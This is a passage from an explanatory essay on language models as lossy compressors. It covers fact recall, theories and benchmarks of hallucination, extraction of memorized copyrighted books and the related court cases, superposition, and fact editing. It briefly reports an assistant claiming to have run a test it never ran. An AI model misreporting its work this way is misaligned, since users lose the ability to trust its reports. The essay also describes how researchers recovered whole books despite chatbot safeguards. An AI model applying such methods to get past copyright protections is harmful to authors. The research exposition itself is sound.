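| Stored facts recalled without reasoning | 63.3% | 84.6% |
| Stored facts recalled after reasoning | 83.4% | 95.9% |

For this model and these facts, rarity mostly affects recall. In models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't state directly, and only 5% to 20% of the facts they hadn't stored. The questions were too simple to need any working out, and Calderon and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps a model recall facts it has already stored.

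Some of the gap between storage and recall comes from the definitions. A fact counts as stored if the model passes either of two tasks, but as known only if it passes all four questions. A model that independently passed each question 90% of the time would pass all four only 66% of the time. The passage may also help the model infer the answer, though Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude facts that were easy to guess. Neither problem easily explains why rare and popular facts differ so much more in recall than in storage, since the same definitions apply to both.

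They also found that models given four answers to choose from were no worse at reverse questions than at direct ones, and took this as evidence that the models had stored the association in both directions. But picking one answer out of four takes only 2 bits of information, so a model could do it and still be far from able to produce the name by itself.

Facts on Wikipedia are also easier than most for a model to store, because developers value the site and other sites copy it. The best models get only 22% to 28% on Li's hardest level, and reasoning made no difference there on average, as you'd expect if the models never stored most of those facts. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) also reviews persistent failures on rare and specialized knowledge, even though larger models do better on average.

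Failures of recall fit poorly with the compression account. A lossy compressor loses a detail by discarding the bits that record it, so asking a different question can't recover the detail. Out of 100 facts from the least-viewed pages, Gemini 3 Pro hadn't stored 5 or 6, but it had stored about 35 others that it couldn't reliably state without reasoning.

Pretraining rewards a model for continuing passages, so viewing the model as a compressed copy of its corpus explains why it can finish the Wikipedia passage. Compression alone gives no reason to expect the fact to be available to somebody who asks about it in a different way, but that doesn't explain why the model fails the question. Allen-Zhu and Li's work provides a better explanation. Their models needed to see a biography in several wordings before they could answer questions about it. A rare fact is likely to appear in fewer wordings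 than a famous one, so a model may store it but have few ways to retrieve it.

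## Theory and tests of hallucination as a compression error

A theory of hallucination has to explain why a language model hasn't stored a fact or can't recall it, and why it then states something false instead of replying that it doesn't know. Lossy storage can explain the missing fact. It's less obvious that it can explain the false statement, since a compressed file can also record which parts it left out.

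*Do You Remember?* (2026) proposes that lossy storage explains both. It argues that a system hallucinates when it rebuilds information from a lossy copy, and hallucinates more when the copy has lost more or the system has more freedom to fill the gaps. Training a model on people's preferences would then treat only a symptom. The theory turns Chiang's remark about compression artifacts into something like a law, which predicts that two models with equally large gaps in their knowledge will make up about as many answers unless one has more freedom than the other.

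### Birthdays that a perfect memory would get wrong

Kalai and Vempala (*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, 2023) showed that some hallucination has nothing to do with storage. They consider arbitrary facts, which no rule determines, such as a stranger's birthday. They assume the model is calibrated, meaning the facts it generates with a given probability turn up about that often in real text.

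Suppose a corpus contains 100 million correct statements of people's birthdays, and 20 million of them are about people whose birthday appears only once. If we hide one statement at random, there is a 20% chance that the rest of the corpus doesn't contain that person's birthday. The next birthday statement someone writes is in almost the same position as the hidden one, so about 20% of new statements will be about people whose birthdays the corpus doesn't contain. This way of estimating what a sample has missed goes back to Alan Turing.

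A calibrated model has to give about 20% of its probability for birthday statements to people whose birthdays are missing from the corpus, as real text does. It can only guess those dates, and 364 out of 365 guesses are wrong, so nearly 20% of the birthday statements it generates are false. The 20 million people who appear once serve only to estimate how much the corpus leaves out. The model may have memorized all of their birthdays, so its false statements are about other people.

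A model that only repeated statements from its corpus would avoid these errors, but it wouldn't be calibrated, and its log-loss would be very high. Pretraining also discourages admissions of ignorance, because they increase log-loss. When the next words in the corpus are an unfamiliar person's birthday, a model that spreads its probability evenly over the year needs 8.5 bits to encode the date. A model that gives 90% of its probability to "unknown" and spreads the rest evenly over the year needs 11.8 bits.

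The theorem does not explain why a model would make errors on arithmetic or on facts that appear several times in the corpus. This limit matters for invented references, the best-known hallucinations. Research papers usually appear many times on the web, on their authors' CVs and in several indexes, so a model has many chances to learn their titles. Kalai and Vempala name limited capacity as a possible cause of invented titles. Lossy storage may therefore be a better explanation for invented references than for invented birthdays.

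*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) tested the prediction in simulations, where hallucination rose roughly linearly with the share of facts seen once in training. Giving extra weight to 312 examples, about 6% of the corpus, halved hallucination in some cases and made the model less calibrated, as the theorem predicts.

The proof depends on simplifying assumptions, and *Innovation* (2026) examines what happens without them. One is, roughly, that the facts missing from the corpus are equally likely to come up. Without it, the proof guarantees nothing once the corpus has more statements than there are plausible unseen statements for each true one. For birthdays, this happens after a few hundred statements.

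### Telling true statements from false ones

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, removed that assumption, so some people can be far more famous than others. They also allowed for questions and for "I don't know" as an answer. If $s$ is the share of the $N$ training examples that are about people seen once, then with at least 99% probability a base model's error rate on birthdays is at least

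$$s - \frac{2}{364} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta,$$

where $\delta$ measures how far the model is from being calibrated. With 100 million examples and $s = 20\%$, the floor is 18.0% minus $\delta$. They also prove that a calibrated model can keep its error rate to about 20.1%, so the floor is close to the best that such a model can do.

This is a special case of a result about errors of any kind. You can turn any language model into a test of whether a statement is true. If there are $|E|$ plausible false statements, the test accepts a statement when the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$. Try this on a pile in which half the statements are true ones from real text and the other half are random false ones. Kalai and colleagues prove that

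$$\text{error rate of the model} \ge 2 \times \text{error rate of the test} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta,$$

where $|V|$ is the number of true statements, usually far smaller than $|E|$.

Suppose the test wrongly accepts 10% of the false statements and wrongly rejects 10% of the true ones, so its error rate is 10%. Each false statement it accepts has a probability above $1/|E|$, so together they make up at least 10% of what the model generates. If the model is calibrated, another 10% of its output is statements that the test rejects, the same share as in real text. Almost all of these are false, because there are too few true statements to add up to 10% at such low probabilities. The model's error rate is therefore at least about 20%.

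Whatever makes truth hard to recognize also makes a base model generate falsehoods. If the corpus never mentions a person, the model can't tell their true birthday from any other date. A model may also be too simple for the task. One that predicts each word from the previous two can't tell whether "completely out of" should continue with "her mind" or "his mind", so it gets at least half of such sentences wrong. A network too small to store all the facts it has seen would also be too simple, so lossy storage is one of several causes of hallucination in this theory.

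Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, though some writers consider it inevitable in general. A program with a list of answers, a calculator and the reply "I don't know" for everything else would never hallucinate, but it would predict text poorly. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) addresses a different proof of inevitability, based on the limits of what programs can compute, and argues that hallucinations can still be made very rare.

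### Tests that reward a guess

Post-training could teach a model to admit ignorance, so the theorem can't explain why assistants still make things up. Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers test them. On a test that gives one point for a right answer and none for anything else, even a 1-in-365 guess at a birthday has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth, WildBench, gave some, though its rules may still score an admission of ignorance below a decent answer with made-up details.

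"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes that each question state how sure the model should be before answering. If the threshold is $t$, a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points, and "I don't know" scores zero. At a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3). A model that is 30% sure would then expect to score −1.8 by answering, compared with 0.3 under the usual rule, which doesn't penalize wrong answers. The paper argues that adding a few more hallucination tests wouldn't be enough as long as the main benchmarks still reward guessing.

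I find the incentive to guess believable, but the evidence for it is thin. The proof that guessing scores better than abstaining is trivial, as Kalai and colleagues say. They surveyed scoring rules but did not test whether changing the rules changes a model's behavior. Llama 3.1 8B declined to answer 95% of the SimpleQA questions, so developers can resist the incentive.

### When limited storage makes a model confident

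*Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (Guo and Li, 2026) makes the strongest case that lossy storage causes false statements as well as gaps in knowledge. It assumes that every statement missing from the training data is false, so there are no true statements the model hasn't seen. The model only has to recognize the true statements in its training data and can reject everything else, which means it fails only if it runs out of memory.

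Suppose the model can spend 7 bits on each fact. It could store a 7-bit fingerprint of every true statement, in a place that it calculates from the statement. Every true statement then passes the check, and a false one passes by luck with probability 1/128. But each person has 364 wrong birthdays, so on average almost three of them pass. Computer scientists have used a related trick, the Bloom filter, since 1970. In general, if the model accepts all the true statements and a share $q$ of the false ones, each fact takes at least

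$$\log_2 \frac{1}{q} \text{ bits}.$$

This holds when true statements are a tiny fraction of the plausible ones. Guo and Li also prove that, under log-loss, the best use of limited memory is to give the same high confidence to every true statement and a share $q$ of the false ones, and zero confidence to the other false statements. No confidence threshold can then separate the true statements from the false ones that received high confidence.

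A model short of memory cannot avoid accepting falsehoods just by forgetting some facts, because the memory needed to reject every falsehood grows without limit as the number of plausible statements grows. With the same memory, a more cautious model accepts fewer false statements but rejects more true ones. With 2.5 bits per fact, a model can accept every true statement and 18% of the false ones, or half the true statements and 0.8% of the false ones.

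Guo and Li trained small transformers to recognize 15,145 random strings of 15 letters. The networks gave some strings outside the set the same high confidence as those in it. They used only about 12% more information than the theoretical minimum for the confidence scores they gave. When training put more weight on recognizing strings in the set, false acceptances rose sharply. Qwen3.5-2B, fine-tuned on 10,000 real book numbers (ISBNs) or random 13-digit numbers, used 14% to 22% more information than the minimum, and its existing knowledge of the world didn't help.

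This explains why the errors are confident, which the blurry JPEG analogy does not. But the networks learned from examples labelled true or false, and pretraining doesn't provide labelled falsehoods. They also only had to judge statements, while a chatbot has to produce them. The theory can't predict how often a released model will hallucinate unless somebody first measures how much memory the model has available for facts.

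### Another meaning of compression failure

Chlon, Karim and Chlon (2025), in *Predictable Compression Failures*, use the language of compression for something else. They study yes-or-no judgments about passages in the prompt, such as whether the evidence supports a claim. To raise the probability of an answer from $q$ to $p$, the evidence must supply at least

$$p \log_2\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log_2\frac{1-p}{1-q} \text{ bits}.$$

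Raising the probability of a correct answer from 10% to 95% takes 2.9 bits of information, and raising it from 2% to 95% takes 5.1 bits. A compression failure occurs when the model answers with less information than required. The procedure gives the model the same passages in several orders, because order alone can change its answer. It lets the model answer only if the measured information meets the requirement.

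In one experiment, each prompt had four passages, of which zero to three supported the answer. Increasing the supporting passages from zero to three reduced hallucinations by 17.6 percentage points and raised accuracy by 45.6 points. In another experiment, a fine-tuned 9-billion-parameter Gemma model declined to answer 24% of 528 questions and hallucinated on at most 0.7% of those it answered. Only 80.5% of its answers were correct. The accuracy and hallucination rates don't add up to 100% because the paper scores them by different criteria.

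The near-zero rate is much less useful than it looks because the procedure measured the information against the correct answer, which a user normally doesn't have. Chlon and colleagues say that in practice a database or another reliable checker would have to supply it. The first version of the paper reported that the measured information rose by 0.375 natural-log units with each supporting passage, but the later version reports that it fell by the same amount. In this test the formula gives the model's loss on the correct answer, so a fall makes sense, but "information budget" is an odd name for a loss.

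The evidence in these experiments is in the prompt, so the results don't show what training discarded. They support the sensible idea that models answer better with more evidence, but not the idea that models hallucinate because they store a lossy copy of the corpus.

### Recognizing a name

A language model seems to have something like an internal marker of where its compression has lost detail. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into many potentially interpretable features. They found features that distinguish athletes or films the model can recall facts about from those it can't. These features came from the base model, yet changing them in the chat version changed whether it refused to answer. The researchers suggest that post-training repurposed an existing mechanism.

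A compressed copy of the facts wouldn't need features that distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones, but a good predictor would. If a model gives 99% of its probability to one birthday for an unfamiliar person and spreads the rest over the other 364 days, the true date usually takes about 15 bits to encode. Spreading the probability evenly takes only 8.5 bits. Pretraining therefore rewards a model for recognizing which names are unfamiliar. These features fit the view of a model as a predictor, and they undermine the claim that a model can't detect when it is guessing. At least part of the time, a model makes up an answer even though it has a signal that the name is unfamiliar.

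### Errors that lossy storage doesn't cover

Some false statements contradict the prompt. According to Kalai and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten attempts when asked how many D's are in DEEPSEEK. The related reasoning model R1 spelled the word out and counted one. When summarizing, models also add claims that the original document doesn't support. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason why such errors must occur, because a checker could compare the summary with the document. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) suggests that models pay too much attention to nearby words and too little to the rest of the context.

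An assistant may also claim to have run a test that it never ran. The training corpus can't contain a record of what the assistant did a minute ago, so there is no stored fact for compression to damage. The evidence that would correct the false claim is in the conversation log.

A strong expectation can also lead a model to a false answer. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) conclude that biased inference, as well as missing knowledge, can cause hallucinations. Similarly, in the cipher experiment, GPT-4 wrote "changed" where the message had "chanted".

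Post-training can increase hallucination, although it also removes many common misconceptions. Kalai and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Zorik Gekhman and others, in which fine-tuning a model on new facts at first reduced hallucinations and later increased them. One plausible reason is that the model learns to state things it hasn't stored. GPT-4 also lost calibration after pretraining.

### Rates in 2026

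Scores on AA-Omniscience, the test that subtracts wrong answers from right ones, have risen quickly. When Jackson and colleagues introduced it in November 2025, the best score was 4.8, and only three models scored above zero. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with 44, according to Artificial Analysis.

The company's "hallucination rate" is easy to misread. Artificial Analysis (2025) defines it as the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right, so it leaves out everything the model answered correctly. In the table, the other columns follow from accuracy and net score:

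| Model, without search | Right | Wrong | Declined | "Hallucination rate" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, first half of 2026 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, October 2026 | about 59% | about 5% | about 36% | about 12% |

GPT-5.5 answered 37% of the questions falsely, not 86%. The rows come from different versions of the test, but Claude Fable 5.1 also gave both more correct answers and more wrong answers than Gemini 4 Carbon when both were tested on the October version. If hallucination were proportional to the information a model has lost, the model with more correct answers should have made fewer errors. The difference must come largely from how readily each model answers when it is unsure, which developers can change without teaching the model more facts.

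Search gives the model documents to read, so the risk shifts from missing facts to misreading. The closest test of this, by the company Vectara, involves no searching. It gives a model a document to summarize and counts the summaries with unsupported claims. A 2026 compilation by the software vendor CodingFleet lists rates of 5.5% for GPT-5.4 Mini, 9.3% for GPT-5.5 and 12.0% for Claude Opus 4.7. These figures are second-hand, and the test doesn't cover searches that return the wrong page or nothing. Kalai and colleagues point out that when a search fails, the usual scoring still rewards guessing.

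## Recovering training text from models, and what courts made of it

Lossy storage may explain some of the false statements models make, but models can also repeat parts of their training text word for word. In December 2023 the New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft, and its complaint included examples of GPT-4 continuing Times articles for hundreds of words with only scattered changes. OpenAI replied that the newspaper had misused the product to get these results. Lawyers have argued ever since about whether a model's parameters contain copies of the works it trained on.

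### What counts as memorizing a text

*The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) defines three terms for this argument. A model has memorized a piece of training data if somebody can reconstruct a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that data from the model, by any means. Extraction is when a user deliberately gets the model to output such a copy. Regurgitation is when the model outputs one, whether or not the user wanted it.

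Under these definitions, a model memorizes text during training, and its outputs can only reveal that it did. OpenAI had claimed that post-training kept its ChatGPT models from memorizing, but in 2023 researchers recovered more than ten thousand pieces of training text that ChatGPT had stored all along. A failed extraction is therefore weak evidence that a model hasn't memorized a text, because someone may find a better method later.

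The economist Tyler Cowen mocked the Times by arguing that you can "find" any newspaper article in a toothpick if you measure it precisely enough and translate the digits into English. Cooper and Grimmelmann answer that the article would come from the measuring instructions, not from the toothpick. Likewise, a chatbot that repeats a speech you pasted in gives no evidence that it memorized the speech. But when a model continues an article beyond the end of the prompt, most of the missing information must be in its parameters.

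A model can produce a recognizable output without having memorized it. OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 3 drew Darth Vader having a bicycle accident in the English town of Telford. No such picture existed for it to copy, so it must have combined things it had learned separately.

### Fifty tokens at a time

The usual test takes 100 tokens of training text, gives a model the first 50, and checks whether it continues with exactly the next 50. With an open model, researchers can instead calculate the probability of the exact continuation:

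$$p = q_{51}\, q_{52} \cdots q_{100},$$

where $q_t$ is again the probability that the model gave to token number $t$. This is the same product that sets the length of a file in arithmetic coding, so the continuation takes $-\log_2 p$ bits. If $p$ is 50%, you would expect to see the passage about once in two tries. Such high values are rare. Even if the model gives every token a probability of 90%, $p$ is only about 0.5%.

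Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, counted a 50-token passage as extracted if the model's probability of producing it was at least 0.1%, which means the whole passage takes at most about 10 bits to encode. To check that passages wouldn't reach this threshold by chance, they ran Llama 3.1 70B on a novel published after its training ended. Apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations, no passage had a probability as high as $10^{-15}$, so each took at least about 50 bits, compared with 10 at the threshold.

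Requiring an exact match misses some memorized text. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *How much more extraction risk do we find when we count near-verbatim*, give the example of the passage in *The Great Gatsby* about careless people who smash things up and retreat. Llama 1 13B's most likely continuation ends with an ellipsis where the book has a full stop. An exact-match test of only this continuation would miss the passage, although the model produces the exact text about one time in seven.

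Tests that use short passages can overstate memorization. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026), OLMo 2 32B correctly produced the next 10 tokens for 7.5% of Wikipedia passages from its training data. It did so about 24% as often for passages from comparable articles outside that data, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memorization was ordinary prediction.

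They turn this comparison into a formal test. Take $N$ unseen passages of the same kind, calculate a score for each, such as its probability, and compare the suspect passage with them:

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \text{number of unseen passages that score at least as high}}{N + 1}.$$

If four of 999 unseen passages score at least as high as the suspect passage, $\hat p$ is 0.005. A passage the model had never seen would score this high at most 0.5% of the time, provided the unseen passages are comparable to the suspect one.

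For books, they set the threshold for Llama 3.1 70B by measuring a similar book from outside the training data. For 50 tokens, it ranged from $10^{-27}$ to $10^{-21}$, or about 90 to 70 bits. A passage can therefore be probable enough to show that the model memorized it but far too improbable to show up in an output anyone would see. They use the term "extractable memorization" only for text that a model would almost certainly produce within a realistic number of tries.

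### All of one book and almost none of another

Books3 is a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that Meta used to train its Llama models. Llama 3.1 70B memorized about 0.6% of random passages from it, by the 0.1% threshold. Defendants in copyright cases have used low averages like this to call memorization a rare bug. But if the books were equally long, memorizing 100 of them in full would raise a model's average by only 0.05 percentage points.

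Cooper and colleagues therefore tested individual books on 14 open models. They chose 200 books from Books3, half at random and half to include popular titles, obscure ones, and works by authors who were suing Meta. In each book, they tested a 100-token passage starting every ten characters. The table gives the share of each book that lies in a passage the model would reproduce exactly at least 1% of the time. All three models in the table were trained on Books3.

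| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 0.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 0.3% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.3% |

Most models memorized hardly anything from most of the books, including *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, the first-named plaintiff in the suit against Meta. But Llama 3.1 70B memorized essentially all of George Orwell's *1984*, and it wrote out nearly all of *Harry Potter* when the researchers gave it the first few words and the chapter headings. They had to supply the headings because the model tended to stop at the end of a chapter. Its output scored 0.992 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

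Other books fall in between, and how much of them can be recovered depends on the length of the prompt. Llama 3.1 70B reproduced about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* at the 0.1% threshold with 50-token prompts, and nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. For the novel published after the model's training, it reproduced nothing beyond the copyright notice even with longer prompts, so the extra context was helping it recall *Beloved* rather than letting it guess the text.

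Limited capacity doesn't explain why the model kept so little of *Sandman Slim*. A novel of 100,000 tokens takes about 34 kilobytes at 2.7 bits per token, so 200,000 such novels would take about 7 gigabytes. A model with 70 billion parameters could hold about 31 gigabytes at the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured in much smaller models. That space also has to serve the rest of its corpus, so what the model keeps depends on which texts training favours.

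Repetition is probably the main reason for the differences between books, as it is for facts. The results for Phi 4, a Microsoft model whose training didn't include whole copyrighted books, fit this explanation. The only passages it could reproduce from a book by Ta-Nehisi Coates were widely copied quotations, including lines from the King James Bible and from Barack Obama's 2004 convention speech. Similarly, the seven largest models all memorized the same two parts of *Beloved*, which contain its most quoted lines.

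But a book's popularity doesn't explain why models of about the same size memorize very different amounts of it. At the 0.1% threshold, Llama 3.1 70B had memorized about 49% of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist*, while Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B had memorized 5.8% and DeepSeek's 67-billion-parameter model 3.9%. The Qwen and DeepSeek models may not have trained on the whole book, but that can't explain the differences among Meta's models, which all trained on Books3. Newer Meta models generally memorized more than older ones of similar size. According to 404 Media, the researchers thought Meta's training choices were the likely cause, perhaps including a decision not to remove duplicate texts.

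Commercial chatbots have safeguards against reciting books. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four chatbots on eleven copyrighted books and recovered 10% or less of the book in most experiments. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, however, returned at least 94% of two of those books and of two public-domain books. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu and Mireshghallah, 2026) found that three commercial models reproduced up to 85% to 90% of some copyrighted books after fine-tuning, and that models from different companies had memorized the same parts of the same books.

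### A JPEG with sharp patches

These results contradict both of the simple accounts given in court. In January 2024, in a case brought by music publishers, Anthropic told the court that Claude's parameters store "statistical correlations", not the texts it learned from. Cooper and Grimmelmann object that a correlation can be arbitrarily specific. English has general patterns, such as adjectives coming before nouns, and very specific ones, such as "regarded" following "widely" in the first sentence of Douglas Adams's *The Restaurant at the End of the Universe*. A model that learns enough patterns of the second kind has memorized the novel.

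Plaintiffs are mistaken when they treat a model as a compressed archive of everything it trained on. Artists suing Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, quoted its chief executive, Emad Mostaque, as saying that the model compressed 100,000 gigabytes of images into a two-gigabyte file that could recreate any of them. He put the number of images at 2 billion, which leaves an average of one byte for each. One byte can distinguish only 256 pictures, so the file can't hold most of the images in recognizable form. Researchers did, however, recover a slightly grainy copy of one training photograph, a portrait of the evangelist Ann Graham Lotz.

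Cooper and Grimmelmann therefore correct Chiang's analogy by saying that not all parts of the JPEG are equally blurry. A model keeps the most frequently copied texts almost without loss, so Chiang's remark that you won't find an exact sequence is wrong for those texts. It keeps almost none of the wording of most others. An ordinary JPEG doesn't vary this much from one part to another.

### Are the parameters a copy?

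In United States law, a copy is an object from which somebody can perceive or reproduce a work, directly or "with the aid of a machine or device". A person can't read *Harry Potter* in a model's 70 billion numbers, but the same is true of the raw numbers in a PDF file. In 1908 the Supreme Court ruled that player-piano rolls didn't count as copies of the music because they were parts of a machine. Congress changed the law the next year. Cooper and Grimmelmann conclude that a model is a copy of any work it has memorized, even though no one can say which parameters hold which work. They don't claim that such a copy is necessarily illegal. A developer can still argue fair use, which permits some copying without the owner's permission.

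A court in Munich reached a similar conclusion on 11 November 2025, in a case that GEMA, the German society for music royalties, brought against OpenAI over song lyrics. The court compared the model to MP3 and JPEG files. It found that the lyrics in ChatGPT's answers were infringing copies and that the model itself contained copies. An appeal was pending in January 2026, according to Ahmed and colleagues.

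The High Court in London reached the opposite conclusion the same month, holding in Getty Images v Stability AI that Stable Diffusion was not itself an infringing copy of Getty's photographs. The two courts applied different laws, so they might have disagreed even about the same model. But they could also both be right about the facts, because a model is more likely to memorize a song lyric, which is short and repeated on many websites, than a typical photograph among 2 billion others in its training data.

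According to Lemley and Cooper's *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models* (2026), no American court has yet ruled on whether a model is a copy of the works it memorized, although more than a hundred lawsuits over generative AI are pending in the United States. Judges have rejected the broader claim that a model infringes simply because it trained on a work. In 2025 two courts in California held that training can be fair use, and in both cases the authors had failed to show that the models could output substantial parts of their books.

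Lemley and Cooper predict that American courts will treat a model as a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract from it. They call this result unsatisfying as policy and propose changes to the law. Lemley has represented AI companies in some of the cases they discuss. In an earlier essay, Cooper and Grimmelmann applied a less demanding test. They noted that the statute covers methods of reproduction "now known or later developed", and compared models to the papyrus scrolls that Vesuvius buried in 79 AD, which contained their texts for centuries before anyone could read them.

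The two tests give different answers for a memorized passage that the model would generate with probability $10^{-20}$. Under the earlier test, the model contains a copy of the passage if some method could reconstruct it. Under the test Lemley and Cooper expect courts to adopt, it doesn't, because nobody could extract the passage in practice. The second test also makes a model's legal status depend on which extraction methods people have found. If fine-tuning makes a book easy to extract, the original parameters might turn out to have been a copy of it, even though nobody changed them.

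The legal risk is greatest for open models, because anyone who downloads one gets the parameters. Cooper and colleagues conservatively estimate that people have downloaded Llama 3.1 70B a million times. If the model is a copy of *Harry Potter*, Meta may have distributed a million copies of the novel, and American courts can award up to $150,000 for each infringed work without proof of the actual loss. A company that keeps its parameters on its own servers doesn't face this distribution claim, even if its model has memorized just as much.

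Uneven memorization also makes it difficult for authors to sue together. In a class action, the plaintiffs have to show that they share legal and factual questions, but whether a model has memorized a book depends on both the book and the model. Tests on Coates's work showed that memorization differs even between books by the same author. Cooper and colleagues conclude that class actions are a poor fit for claims about memorization, because somebody would have to test every book on every model.

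## Evidence from inside the network

Nobody can point to the parameters that hold *Harry Potter*, but researchers can test whether recited passages, facts and general procedures depend on different parameters by removing or changing some of them and seeing what the model can no longer do. Researchers have also found a separate kind of lossy compression in the numbers a network calculates as it reads.

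### Two features in one number

Researchers often think of a feature, such as "this clause is about music", as a direction in the space of a layer's representations. A representation made of 500 numbers has room for only 500 directions at right angles to one another. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that a small network can represent more features than there are numbers in its representation if the features rarely occur together. They call this superposition.

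The smallest case has two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and a single number $h$ to hold them. The network stores $h = x_1 - x_2$ and recovers the features as

$$x_1' = \max(0, h), \qquad x_2' = \max(0, -h).$$

If $x_1$ is 0.8 and $x_2$ is 0, then $h$ is 0.8 and the network recovers both values exactly. If $x_2$ is 0.5 instead, $h$ is 0.3, and the network outputs 0.3 and 0. This error is called interference.

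The alternative is to store only $x_1$ and always guess the average value of $x_2$. Suppose each feature is present with probability $p$, independently of the other, and when present is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. The total average squared error over both features is $p^2/3$ if they share the number and $p/3 - p^2/4$ if the network drops one. When each feature is present 10% of the time, sharing gives an error of 0.003 and dropping one gives 0.031. Sharing is better until $p$ reaches 4/7, and when both features are always present, its error is four times as large. Elhage and colleagues found a similarly abrupt switch between strategies in networks they trained.

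They also trained a network to fit five features of unequal importance into two numbers. When the features were always present, it kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two pairs whose members pointed in opposite directions. At 90% it kept all five, pointing to the corners of a pentagon. In a regular pentagon, a feature with value 1 makes its two neighbours seem to have a value of 0.31 and the other two a value of −0.81. The network can remove the 0.31 by subtracting a small constant, and it then sets negative values to zero. Without the step that removes negative values, it never helps to store more features than there are numbers, which is called superposition.

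Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026), in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, have since proved upper and lower bounds on the error of such networks, and the bounds are tight when features are very rare. The toy models in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) tended to represent frequent features better, and they represented most features either almost fully or hardly at all. Pan and colleagues' small model had a similar cutoff for facts.

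### Counting the features

In a real network nobody knows the true features, so Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, estimate them with a sparse autoencoder, the tool that found the features for familiar names. They calculate each feature's share of the total activity, take the entropy $H$ of these shares in bits, and define

$$F = 2^H, \qquad \psi = \frac{F}{N},$$

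where $F$ is the effective number of features and $N$ the number of neurons. Four features with shares of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 have an entropy of 1.75 bits, so they count as 3.4 features. If two neurons represent them, $\psi$ is 1.7. Bereska and colleagues call anything above 1 lossy compression, because features then have to interfere. This stretches Shannon's theorem, which limits the number of bits, not the number of neurons.

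The measure works well in toy models, where it correlates at 0.94 with reference values calculated from the networks' weights. For one layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model, the paper's text gives 5,600 effective features, or about 11 per neuron, but a figure caption gives 10,000, or about 20 per neuron, for what seems to be the same layer. Bereska and colleagues warn that the counts depend on how the autoencoder was built and recommend using the counts only for comparisons. In one such comparison, the count fell sharply when a network learning clock arithmetic began to generalize, which fits the shrinking description lengths in the grokking experiments.

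Networks that sort or reverse short sequences never had more than one effective feature per neuron, and they failed when Bereska and colleagues compressed them into fewer dimensions. This is probably because a procedure like sorting needs most of its features for every input, so the features can't share neurons. Facts about particular people or places are needed only occasionally, so superposition should suit them much better.

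Like the information bottleneck study by Conklin and colleagues, this work measures compression of the text a network is reading, not of its training corpus.

### Finding a fact and changing it

A transformer has attention layers, which move information between tokens, and feed-forward layers, which process the numbers for each token separately. In 2021, Mor Geva and others described the feed-forward layers as key-value memories. In a simplified form, such a layer takes an input $x$ and adds

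$$\sum_i \max(0, k_i \cdot x)\, v_i.$$

Each key $k_i$ is a pattern, and each value $v_i$ is what the layer adds when the input matches that pattern. A key that matches "the Space Needle" might have a value that makes "Seattle" more probable. This looks like a database lookup, except that keys that only partly match the input also contribute.

The editing method ROME, which Kevin Meng and others published in 2022, uses this picture to change single facts. Suppose a weight matrix $W$ turns the key $k$ for a subject into $Wk$, and we want it to produce $v$ instead. The simplest edit is

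$$W' = W + \frac{(v - Wk)\,k^{\mathsf T}}{k^{\mathsf T}k}.$$

Now $W'k = v$, and any input at right angles to $k$ produces the same output as before. But an input that overlaps $k$ by a tenth gets a tenth of the change. Since superposition makes directions overlap, editing a fact about Paris can also change the output for Marseille. ROME reduces this side effect by using statistics about other subjects from a large corpus.

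Researchers therefore score an edit by checking whether the model gives the new answer to the original prompt, whether it does so when the prompt is reworded, and whether its answers about similar subjects stay the same. A database needs none of these checks because it guarantees local updating. These scores don't measure whether facts that depend on the edited one also change. If someone changes the country of Paris to Italy in a database, a query that looks up the Eiffel Tower's city and then that city's country returns Italy. The edit above doesn't guarantee this in a language model.

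Meng and others chose which layer to edit by causal tracing, a method for finding where a model holds a fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives an example using GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. After "The Space Needle is in the city of", GPT-J gives "Seattle" a probability of 92.3%. Adding random noise to the numbers representing "The Space Needle" lowers that probability to 0.1%. Researchers then restore the original numbers at a few layers at a time. The layers that raise the probability of "Seattle" again are supposed to hold the fact.

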